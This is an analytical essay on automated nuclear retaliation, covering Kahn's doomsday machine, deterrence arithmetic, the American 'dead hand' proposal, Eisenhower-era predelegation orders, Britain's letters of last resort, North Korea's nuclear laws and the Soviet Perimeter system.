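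A machine that launches a country's ordinary nuclear weapons at an attacker is closer to Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine, in which each side automatically destroys the other, than to his Doomsday Machine. He thought the Homicide Pact Machine had many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form. His objection about control applies to any automatic system, but his objection about scale applies less to one that launches a limited response.

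### When a threat deters

A simple inequality shows when making retaliation more certain would change an attacker's decision. Let *g* be what the attacker expects to gain, *L* what it would lose if the victim retaliated, and *p* the chance of retaliation as the attacker sees it. The threat deters the attack if

*p* × *L* > *g*

Suppose an attacker gains 10 by attacking and loses 1,000 if the other side retaliates. The threat then works if the attacker believes the chance of retaliation is above 1%. If it puts the chance of a human response at 0.5%, its expected loss is only 5, so it attacks, and a machine that raised that estimate above 1% would prevent the war. If it already puts the chance at 50%, its expected loss is 500, so it doesn't attack. A machine that made retaliation certain would double the expected loss to 1,000 without changing the attacker's decision.

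In Schelling's own version of the calculation, the attacker keeps the gain only if the victim does not retaliate, so the threshold is *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*), or 0.99% with these numbers. Because the losses from nuclear war would far exceed almost anything a country could gain from it, a small chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack. The case for a machine therefore depends on an attacker being almost sure that people would not respond.

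The inequality treats *L* as fixed, although a successful first strike would destroy some of the weapons that a machine could otherwise launch in reply. It also assumes that leaders calculate, understand the threat, and see the same gains and losses as the people trying to deter them. In practice nobody can measure *p* well enough to tell 0.5% from 2%.

It also assumes that an attacker loses nothing by waiting. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analysed how each side's fear of what the other fears might multiply a small initial chance of attack. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20% chance that the enemy will strike first and inflict a loss of 1,000 on his country. Waiting then carries an expected loss of 200. If striking first would remove that danger, the threat of retaliation deters him only if *p* is above 21%, instead of 1%. An automatic system might increase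 *p*, but if it looked likely to launch by mistake, it would also make him more afraid to wait. For this reason, Kahn warned against forces that look "trigger-happy".

Finally, the inequality counts only deliberate attacks and ignores wars that the threat starts by accident. Schelling accounted for these wars by assuming that a threat more likely to be carried out is also more likely to go off by accident, just as a watchdog keener to bite burglars is also keener to bite passers-by. Suppose a country gains 1 from the enemy's restraint and would lose 100 in a war, and its threat is a tenth as likely to start a war by accident as to be carried out if the enemy defies it. In his formula, the threat is worth making only if the chance of carrying it out is below about 10%. For a machine certain to respond, the chance of an accident would have to be below about 1%. A country that expected to lose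 more from an attack could reasonably accept a higher risk of accident, and whether the threat is worth making depends heavily on how likely false alarms are.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin, is the best-known modern case for automation. They start from the shrinking time available to respond. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive, but a RAND engineer they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes between launch and impact. They also worry that an enemy could use stealthy cruise missiles to disable the command system before the main attack.

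*The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019), a reply to critics, suggests that the president decide beforehand how to respond to different attacks. Software would then detect an attack, pick the response from the approved options and direct the forces to carry it out. This would change the sequence from "detect-decide-direct" to "decide-detect-direct".

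*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) made the proposal more specific. After an election, in peacetime, the president and his advisers would consider a range of possible first strikes and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of the choice that best fitted the attack, but he would still decide. In automatic mode, the system would detect incoming weapons, match the strike to the closest scenario and itself authorise the response chosen for it. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary that he had done so.

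Some of the benefits don't depend on the automatic mode. Lowther and McGiffin complain that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would face their hardest decision without practice. Working through scenarios in advance would help prepare them even if they still made the decision themselves. The automatic mode adds a response when the president is dead, out of contact or too slow.

Lowther and McGiffin say their system would avoid giving artificial intelligence the authority to decide, since the president would have chosen the responses himself in advance. But a real attack is unlikely to match any of his scenarios exactly, so software would have to determine which one was closest. Suppose the president had chosen a small response to an attack on a remote base and a massive one to an attack on Washington. If a missile were heading somewhere between the two, the software would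 have to select one of those responses. The system would also retaliate when it detected incoming weapons, before any explosion had confirmed that the attack was real.

A computer can save minutes once sensors have detected a missile, but it can't help if a stealthy cruise missile evades the sensors. A system that waited for an explosion before retaliating would avoid this problem, but it would have to survive the first strike.

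They do propose safeguards. They would use separate algorithms for narrow tasks, such as checking whether a heat signature comes from a missile, and they oppose using a general artificial intelligence. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before passing on an assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed. This should prevent some false launches. But if the algorithms disagreed after an attack had killed the people meant to step in, there might be no retaliation, which is the failure the automatic mode is supposed to prevent.

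The first article drew mostly critical reactions. One response in War on the Rocks, the online magazine that had published it, called for a better-informed debate than "Terminator GIFs and exasperated tweets". Lowther replied that critics expected machines to be perfect while accepting that people make mistakes from stress, groupthink and bias. He argued that nuclear forces have avoided disaster through layers of protection rather than perfect individuals, and that an automated system would need the same. He also expected AI's limitations to shrink and warned that Russia and China would not wait. His comparison with human error is fair, but an automatic mode removes the human decision, which is one of the existing layers, and the comparison doesn't settle whether the resulting system would have more protection or less.

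### Whether it would deter

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Depp and Scharre (2024) call for the United States to reject dead-hand systems explicitly and strengthen its ability to retaliate after an attack, rather than "gambling humanity's future on an algorithm". The country's hard-to-find missile submarines already provide much of that ability. An automatic launch system would add little deterrence if the submarines already convince an attacker that retaliation is likely.

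Submarine crews still need an order, so this argument is weaker against the fear of a decapitation strike than against the fear of losing the weapons. To block that order, an attacker would have to cut off the president, his successors and the airborne command posts. Lowther disagrees with arms control advocates who think new weapons pose little threat to these forces and their communications. However, neither he nor McGiffin offers evidence that Russian or Chinese leaders think the chance of American retaliation is close to 1%.

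In their first article, Lowther and McGiffin themselves listed a stronger second-strike force as an alternative, perhaps with missiles that move by road and rail. They objected that this would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans in the first strike. A dead hand would not save those people if deterrence failed, because launching sooner does not stop missiles already in flight. A dead hand might let the country fire silo missiles that it would otherwise lose, and supporters of such systems also argue that assured retaliation lets leaders wait.

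Even a well-built machine cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, an American bomber sets off a Soviet doomsday machine before the Soviet leader has announced it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's, recounts this in an extract published by WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster. Even if a government announced its machine, an enemy might not believe it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that leaders dislike giving up control, that states would not share source code that might reveal a weakness, and that a government could claim to have a machine to get the benefit without the danger. Public announcements might still be somewhat credible because a leader would be risking his reputation, and spies or intercepted messages might confirm them.

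A machine can deter an enemy who isn't certain that it exists or is switched on. In the earlier example, there was a 0.5% chance that people would retaliate, and the threshold for deterrence was 1%. If an active machine would always respond, the attacker would be deterred by believing there was slightly more than a 0.5% chance that one existed and was switched on. This makes a secret or doubtful machine more useful than it first appears, but it also makes bluffing more attractive. A government that could get the same effect from a rumour would have little reason to risk building the machine.

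Leaders need the power to cancel a launch so they can stop the machine after a false alarm, but an enemy may then expect them to cancel a real retaliation too, just as he expected them not to order one. This matters less for a machine meant only to retaliate after a strike kills the leaders, because letting them cancel a launch while they are alive doesn't weaken the threat that applies once they are dead. But designers must then decide how long the machine should wait for leaders who may be alive and unable to reach it. A longer wait gives leaders more time to correct a mistake, but also gives an enemy more time to destroy the machine.

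### Automatic threats and aggression

Automation can make an aggressor's threats believable as well as a defender's. Schwartz and Horowitz imagine Russia invading Estonia and announcing that a computer will launch nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Normally NATO might doubt the threat, since carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation against Russia. If Russian leaders had really handed the decision to a computer, their reluctance would no longer matter, and NATO would have the last clear chance to avoid a war. In a survey experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz, automation made such threats modestly more effective.

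The aggressor has the advantage of choosing when to activate the machine and which action will trigger it, leaving its opponent to back down or risk disaster. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation would especially tempt states that fear decapitation, though a government losing a conventional war might also turn to it. Enemies might more readily believe a claim of automation from an autocrat known to distrust his own military. Schwartz and Horowitz still expect most leaders to avoid automation because the machine could malfunction or be hacked. Using such a threat once would also give a state's rivals a strong reason to build their own machines.

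### Two automated sides

Kahn imagined a version of his Doomsday Machine that monitored world events and would destroy the world if the Soviet Union broke any rule in an American "criminal code". In this scenario, the Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine.

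Two machines with more modest rules could still turn one mistake into a war. Suppose countries A and B each have a system in automatic mode that launches when it detects incoming missiles. A's sensors wrongly report an attack, and its machine launches. B's sensors then correctly report an attack, and B's machine launches as designed. If each machine has an independent one in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance of war starting this way is about two in 1,000, since a mistake on either side is enough.

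If people controlled B's weapons, A's leaders could call while their missiles were in flight and explain the mistake. B's leaders might not believe them, or might retaliate anyway, but they could also wait to see how much damage the missiles did. If a machine controlled B's weapons, the call would help only if someone in B could switch the machine off and chose to do so before it launched them.

A confrontation could also build up in smaller steps. A's software might raise the alert level when B's bombers leave their bases, and B's software might count A's higher alert as evidence of an approaching attack. Each reaction would then strengthen the other side's reason to react. People can fall into the same pattern, but they usually take hours or days, so someone may notice. Software could go through several rounds before anyone understood the first. The danger depends on the trigger conditions.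 A machine that requires several nuclear explosions on its own territory would not launch merely because the other side had gone on alert, though it would still respond to an attack that had begun by mistake.

In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading contributed to a fall that wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars within minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz cite it as evidence that modern computer systems can fail. Programs that different firms had designed separately reacted to the same falling prices and drove them down further. The crash shows that such a chain reaction can happen without anyone intending it, but it is weak evidence of how likely one would be between nuclear forces. Trading programs react to one another all day, whereas two launch systems would be dormant most of the time and might have few signals to exchange. A launched missile also cannot be recalled,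 while share prices recovered most of their losses the same day and exchanges cancelled some of the trades.

After the crash, American regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading when prices move sharply. A pause does investors little harm and gives people time to find out what went wrong. Designers of a retaliation system could add a similar pause, but a real attack would also produce sudden, alarming signals, so the system would pause just when its owners most wanted it to act.

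## Authority given in advance to people: the documentary record

No government has published an order giving a machine authority to launch nuclear weapons. But American presidents gave that authority to military officers, and some of their orders are now public. These orders are the closest documented precedent, and they show what conditions presidents set when delegating the decision.

In July 1948 President Truman told defence officials that an atomic bomb "isn't a military weapon" and left the stockpile with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead of giving it to the armed services, according to Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, became the first president to approve nuclear use in advance, even though he understood the reason for civilian custody. A *Memorandum of Conference with the President*,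 published by the State Department, records him recalling the danger that an officer "acting without civil restraint" might start a war.

### Air defence

President Eisenhower first gave advance authority for defence against bombers. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended making nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defences. Bombers flew high and fast, and a nuclear blast could destroy one without a direct hit. Because crews would have little time to fire, the panel also wanted the military to have "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). The panel expected little harm on the ground because it calculated that all the air-defence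 weapons together would have about the explosive power of a single strategic bomb.

Eisenhower signed the authorisation on 18 April 1956. It covered air attacks on American territory and in the coastal zones where approaching aircraft had to identify themselves. Computers helped guide some of the weapons, but officers held the authority to fire them. General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, told a magazine in 1957 that he could use any weapon against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody", though he expected to be on the telephone when it went off.

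During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told air-defence units around Florida to use only conventional warheads. General John Gerhart, the head of NORAD, objected that most of the country's Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile units had none. The chiefs kept the restriction but said units could use nuclear weapons if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated a wider attack. Senior officers could therefore narrow a standing authorisation as long as communications worked. Their exception also required somebody to judge whether events elsewhere indicated such an attack.

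### Writing the conditions

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a broader "Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" ("expenditure" is the military word for use). *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, written the following year by the executive secretary of the National Security Council, summarised it. The authorization added defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad against Soviet or Chinese forces, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. Authority could extend down to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. The authorization would take effect only after the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and the president had approved them.

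Wellerstein (2020) explains in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* that an early draft, from February 1957, already ruled out using nuclear weapons in response to minor attacks. Commanders could use only the number and size of weapons they needed against the necessary military targets, and had to report to the president immediately afterwards.

Officials then had to define an attack. A draft from August 1958 described it as a major assault that posed an "immediate and vital military threat" to the United States or its major forces. Lay, checking the draft for the White House, found several problems. A single submarine trying to slip into a major American port apparently met the definition. The draft allowed commanders to assume that any unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, but Lay asked whether it might come from a Middle Eastern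 country. It also allowed them to strike attacking forces inside Soviet or Chinese territory, which with long-range weapons might amount to retaliation described as defence.

Eisenhower also had doubts, which he raised at a meeting in December 1958. The State Department published the notes as *Memorandum of Conference with the President, and Department of State*. He asked whether, if an enemy submarine hit an aircraft carrier with two torpedoes, the commander would decide that he must destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also did not want anyone to treat an incident like the sinking of the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as a major attack on the fleet. The notes record his point that there was an "infinite variety of conditions". His officials replied that the paper set out only principles, and that separate instructions for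 each commander would deal with such cases.

Eisenhower approved the general instructions in early 1959 and kept revising them until May 1960. In late 1959 he approved separate instructions for the heads of the Atlantic and European commands and Strategic Air Command. He wrote parts of the text himself, and at one meeting said that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", as Burr (2001) recounts in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

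### What the orders required

The instructions applied when there was no time for the president or his successor to make a specific decision. The defence secretary could also order retaliation if the enemy had attacked the United States with nuclear weapons and the president and his successors were out of reach. Overseas, a commander could use nuclear weapons only if Soviet or Chinese forces attacked major American forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2001). Such an attack could be conventional. In Burr's example, the European commander could have responded with nuclear weapons if a conventional invasion of West Germany had overwhelmed the American troops there.

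The text for Strategic Air Command (SAC), which the State Department published as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, was based on the expectation that the president would normally order retaliation himself. SAC's commander had to make sure nobody assumed the delegated authority "through accident or misinformation". He could retaliate only against the enemy identified as responsible, and only after procedures approved by the president had confirmed that a nuclear attack had occurred. His authority lapsed as soon as anyone could reach the president or a successor.

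The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* sets a more troubling condition. The Atlantic commander had to prepare every possible means of communication beforehand and use "all means available" to find out whether an attack had occurred. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible. Censors have removed the text around this sentence, so he may have needed other evidence too. Read by itself, it let him infer an attack from a loss of communications, much as a machine might. The same instructions required him to warn the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

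These copies may be drafts rather than the final orders, but a later summary supports their outline. In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, described the updated instructions in a one-page memorandum, *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), which lists four emergencies. The National Security Archive has published the memorandum.

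| Emergency | Did the commander have to try to reach the president first? | What could he attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Not if the delay would stop him from preventing the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would stop him from preventing the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
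| Nuclear attack on the United States, calling for retaliation | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union, in a strategic attack |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort consistent with preserving his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom where time was short and where the weapons would explode far from cities. Bundy attributed the distinction to Eisenhower, who thought using nuclear weapons was much less serious if they would hit only military forces. Feaver and Geers also find the case for delegating stronger for defensive weapons, which are useful only for a short time and put less pressure on the enemy to escalate.

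### Kennedy, Johnson and after

Eisenhower's staff showed John F. Kennedy the instructions on 19 January 1961, the day before his inauguration. Later that month Bundy, then on Kennedy's staff, warned him that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the orders in force, so they applied during the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis. According to Burr, Kennedy did not want to overturn a major military decision by Eisenhower, the general who had commanded the D-Day landings.

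By January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had concluded that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest". He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and thought that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions, as the National Security Archive notes in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Johnson did so on the understanding that they were basically the same as Eisenhower's. When Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the presidential election, talked publicly about such delegations that autumn, Johnson denied that any existed.

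The orders, by then code-named "Furtherance", changed in October 1968. Until then, they had provided for attacking both the Soviet Union and China, and for answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, told Johnson that an attack might be accidental and that commanders needed the option of a limited response. He also recommended answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, supported the changes and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous", according to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968). All the chiefs agreed, and Johnson signed the new orders the next day.

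Several presidents and defence secretaries had reviewed those orders over nine years. In *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, Burr (2012) asks why nobody removed the dangerous provisions earlier, particularly as McNamara had pressed for more flexible war plans since the start of the decade. The main war plan had let a president spare China since about 1963, but apparently nobody had given the same instruction to commanders acting without a president. A mistake in a machine's trigger conditions could go uncorrected in the same way, since officials would seldom see the conditions and never see them used.

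The later history is unclear. Richard Nixon inherited the revised orders. Feaver and Geers cite reports that the government planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the delegations, but Blair's research indicates that pre-delegation continued until at least the late 1980s. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cited unnamed sources who said that some elements of pre-delegation still existed.

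### Choosing commanders over the alternatives

Officials could have relied on presidential succession instead of delegating authority. Feaver and Geers doubt that this would have worked in a nuclear war, because an attack on Washington might kill most of the successors, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Command could also have passed automatically down the military hierarchy, but that would have had a weaker legal basis and might have left several people acting as president at once as communications failed and returned. A network built to survive every possible attack would have been prohibitively expensive, if engineers could build it at all, while advance orders cost almost nothing.

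Having several delegates also makes it more likely that somebody survives to retaliate. Suppose, for illustration, that seven commanders each have an even chance of surviving an attack and being able to send orders. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one can act is more than 99%. But if each also has a one in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one does so is about seven in 1,000. Feaver and Geers put the real number of commanders with advance authority at up to seven, although the orders did not give them all the same powers.

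It is uncertain how closely those commanders would have followed the orders. Eisenhower had great confidence in them, but in 1957 General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. LeMay did not violate the later instructions, which required confirmation that an attack had taken place, because he had left the command before Eisenhower approved them. But his remark shows that a senior officer could see his authority very differently from how the president saw it.

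Authority may also have spread further than the official documents allowed. Daniel Ellsberg, the former Defense Department analyst, said during Jimmy Carter's presidency that some field commanders down to the rank of major had held presidential authority to order a nuclear attack, NZPA reported in *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*. The declassified documents do not confirm this. They set a much higher minimum rank, and Eisenhower insisted that commanders not delegate their authority further without his specific approval.

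Secrecy limited the scrutiny these arrangements received. In early 1960 officials worried that a congressional committee might ask about advance authorisations. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that one of them suggested getting the committee's chairman to keep the question from coming up. Much of the text of the commanders' instructions is still secret. Censors withheld five consecutive pages of the Atlantic commander's instructions and most of the European commander's, which the State Department published as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*. The missing passages could contain further safeguards, or exceptions to the ones described here.

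No commander ever used these orders in the emergency they were written for, a nuclear attack that cut him off from the president. The absence of a mistaken launch is only modest evidence that the orders were safe, because commanders could normally reach Washington in those years. The record does not show how they would have behaved after losing contact during a war.

### Britain's letters of last resort

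In Britain, by contrast, each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear missile submarines, with instructions for what to do if an attack has destroyed the government and killed everyone entitled to order a launch. Each submarine carries its copy in a locked safe. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened, so nobody else learns their contents.

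A prime minister's letter can reportedly order the submarine's commander to retaliate, forbid retaliation, leave the decision to the commander, or place the submarine under an ally's command. An enemy cannot know which instruction the letter contains.

Before opening the prime minister's letter, the submarine commander must conclude that the government has gone, using checks that remain mostly secret but reportedly include whether BBC radio is still broadcasting. He then has to decide what the letter requires in circumstances its writer could not foresee, and get his crew to carry it out. The prime minister has made a choice in advance, as a leader activating a machine would, but several people still have to act before a missile leaves the submarine.

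### North Korea's law and constitution

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces looks closer to a promise of machine retaliation. It requires a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the command and control system. It also gives all decisive powers over nuclear weapons to Kim Jong Un, who is assisted by a command organisation whose members he appoints.

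North Korea's revised constitution also allows Kim to delegate nuclear authority. South Korea released the text in May 2026, and 38 North, in *Quick Take*, thinks it combines amendments from a parliamentary session that March with some from earlier sessions. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the top state body. It adds that he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization", in the translation by the Institute for the Study of War in *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). The Institute's commentary says at one point that he "should" delegate, but its translation makes delegation optional, and 38 North also reads the article that way.

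Many news reports that May merged the two texts, implying that the constitution now required an automatic strike if Kim died. The word "automatically" appears in the 2022 law, and the constitution's article on delegation does not order a strike. Neither text mentions sensors or software that would send a launch order. "Automatically" can describe a duty that people must carry out without waiting for further orders. Burr, for example, uses "automatic" for the American response planned before 1968, although generals would have had to order it.

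Delegation would help Kim counter the threat of a decapitation strike. South Korea has openly planned precision strikes on North Korea's missile launchers and leadership, and the Institute thinks that launchers scattered in remote areas might lose contact with him in a war. The Institute describes the constitution as North Korea's first mention of delegation, but 38 North believes that the arrangement has existed for years and that the 2022 law already contained it. In both interpretations, the authority is delegated to a command organisation rather than a machine. North Korea could have built an automatic system in secret, but neither document is evidence that it has.

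### Which conditions a machine could apply

Software could apply some of the conditions in the American orders. A machine can test whether its link to the president works, stop when the link returns and report what it has done. It might give up its authority more reliably than a general during a battle, unless an enemy blocked or faked the signal. Designers could also bar it from attacking certain countries or limit how many weapons it may use.

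Making "every effort" to reach the president is harder to program. A machine can try every line on a list, but a commander can also send an aircraft or ask a passing ship to relay a message. A commander of forces overseas must also weigh another attempt against the danger of losing those forces, whereas a machine would need a fixed time limit.

Authentication can only be partial. Software can require several instruments to register an explosion, but those instruments cannot rule out the kind of accident that McNamara feared a commander would mistake for an attack.

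Proportionality has the same difficulty. A limit of ten warheads is easy to enforce, but ten may be far too many for the attack in question. To apply Eisenhower's rule overseas, a machine would have to distinguish an attempt to destroy a fleet from an incident like the sinking of the *Panay*, and that distinction depends on what the attacker intended. Designers could substitute a threshold, such as the loss of three ships, but an enemy might sink three ships without wanting a wider war, or sink only two as the start of one.

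A machine could recall bombers much as a commander would, by sending their crews a message, but neither could recall a ballistic missile.

A nuclear attack on the homeland is probably the easiest of Bundy's four emergencies to define in terms a machine could check, since explosions and broken communications are easier to measure than an enemy's intentions at sea. It is also the one for which the orders authorised a strategic attack on the Soviet Union.

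## The Soviet Perimeter system

American presidents prepared for a decapitation strike by giving several generals the authority to retaliate. Soviet planners also wanted to ensure that a launch order could still reach the missiles after such a strike. Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s, uses missiles that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. If an attack cut the normal links to the nuclear forces, these missiles would fly across the country broadcasting the order to launch. Most of the evidence suggests that officers in a bunker would first have had to decide whether to retaliate, although journalists and some analysts call the system the "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that could retaliate without human help.

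### The Soviet launch sequence

In the late 1960s Soviet missile designers disagreed so fiercely about nuclear strategy that people called the dispute the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending that the country plan to ride out an attack and then retaliate. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains why planners did not rely on launch on warning. American missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. The Soviet Union also had no radars abroad, so it would detect an attack late, leaving its leaders little time to respond.

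To ride out an attack, the Soviet Union needed a command system that would still work afterwards. In peacetime, Soviet launch equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. Leaders and officers had to enable it in several steps, which Podvig reconstructs as follows.

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm and classifies it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch.
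2. Once officers have validated the alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff's command centre calls the leaders on a secure network named Kavkaz. The call probably has to include the head of state, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agree, they send a preliminary command from portable terminals called Cheget, the Russian "nuclear suitcases". This command opens the channels that can carry a launch order, but it does not order a launch.
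4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders then order a launch, or decide not to.

The preliminary command does not launch anything, so leaders could send it on evidence too weak to justify a nuclear war. They could also decline to retaliate after an explosion. Gennady Khromov, who knew the Soviet programme, told Podvig in an interview that leaders might have treated a single explosion as an accident. He also said that designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

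In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began strengthening its forces so that it could retaliate while an attack was still under way. This required missiles that could launch even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. The procedure still allowed a launch order only after explosions had occurred.

### What Perimeter adds

The preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post to order a launch itself, in case the leaders die before they can. The post may do so only if it detects nuclear explosions and has lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.

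Perimeter is one way to deliver the launch order. Blair described a full rehearsal in a New York Times opinion article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). On 13 November 1984, the General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site on the lower Volga. That missile took off and relayed the order to Kazakhstan, where an intercontinental missile launched automatically from its silo towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

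According to Blair, the General Staff's message in a war would contain part of the codes that unlock the weapons, and this would allow the station to act alone. A buried low-frequency antenna could reach command missiles up to 600 miles away. These missiles would broadcast for about half an hour while flying over the missile fields.

Podvig (2026) writes in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that any silo missiles that survived the attack would launch automatically on receiving the signal broadcast by a Perimeter missile. Their crews would not have to agree, whereas in the American missile fields two crews have to turn their keys. Later versions of Perimeter can also send the order to mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

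### Who decides in the reserve post

Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, names Blair's source as Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control. Khodorkovsky is an exiled Kremlin critic who founded the investigative group Dossier Center. Blair said he had interviewed several Russians who designed or operated the system, and that American officials had confirmed key details. Yarynich later published his own account in a 2003 book.

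The journalists David Hoffman and Nicholas Thompson brought the system to a wider public in 2009. Hoffman had interviewed Yarynich, and Thompson had spoken with him at length, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, summarised Thompson's article. Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers?* drew on several of these accounts to model how a nuclear war might start by mistake.

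| Account | What people in the reserve post do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blair, 1993 | A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures"; everything else is automatic | Interviews with Russian designers and operators, and with American officials |
| Yarynich | Officers make the final decision | His own work on nuclear command and control |
| Hoffman | A few duty officers make the final decision | Interviews, including with Yarynich |
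| Thompson | One man in a bunker has the authority to retaliate | Interviews, including with Yarynich |
| Barrett | An operator makes the final decision with little information beyond the instruments | Published accounts |
| Podvig, 2025 | Somebody has to assess the situation, but how freely is unknown | Yarynich's book and a 1985 Communist Party document |

In Barrett's account, Perimeter can launch without the national leaders, but a human operator is still involved. His introduction says the system allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership", which could be read as describing a machine acting alone. He later places a human operator in the bunker, and his diagram of how a mistaken launch could happen includes a step in which the operator lets it go ahead.

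All six accounts therefore have people in the post, but they disagree about whether those people judge the evidence or only operate the equipment. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Yarynich contributed to nearly all of it. Even Podvig relies on his book for the preliminary command, the need for confirmed explosions and the conditions on the reserve post. Yarynich's errors or omissions could therefore appear in every account. However, he was in a position to know, and his correction made the system sound less sensational than Blair's article had.

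The word "automatic" has added to the confusion. In comments under Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig complained that Blair had confused individual missiles' ability to launch without their crews with the largely separate question of whether a machine would decide to retaliate.

### The proposal for an automatic mode

The most important publicly available document is an internal memorandum from 1985 by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party Central Committee's department for military industry. He listed ways to make the strategic forces more effective and complained that a proposal to create "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, top commanders would activate the system in a crisis and, he added in brackets, notify the adversary.

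Khodorkovsky dates Perimeter's entry into service to January 1985, and a senior official was asking for a fully automatic system that same year. This is good evidence that Perimeter did not operate automatically at the time. Podvig concludes that Soviet command and control never did. However, one memorandum cannot rule out a change in the Soviet Union's last six years, and Khodorkovsky reports a more cautious version of Podvig's view, that no documentary evidence shows the Soviet system ever worked in a fully automatic mode.

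In 2006 Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. Twenty years later he wrote that the command procedure had made automatic operation possible in principle. Leaders would normally send the preliminary command after detecting missiles. If they sent it at the start of a crisis, the system would need only confirmation of an attack, which equipment could supply. His 2006 statement may have been about how the system was run, but it was too broad as a description of what the system could do.

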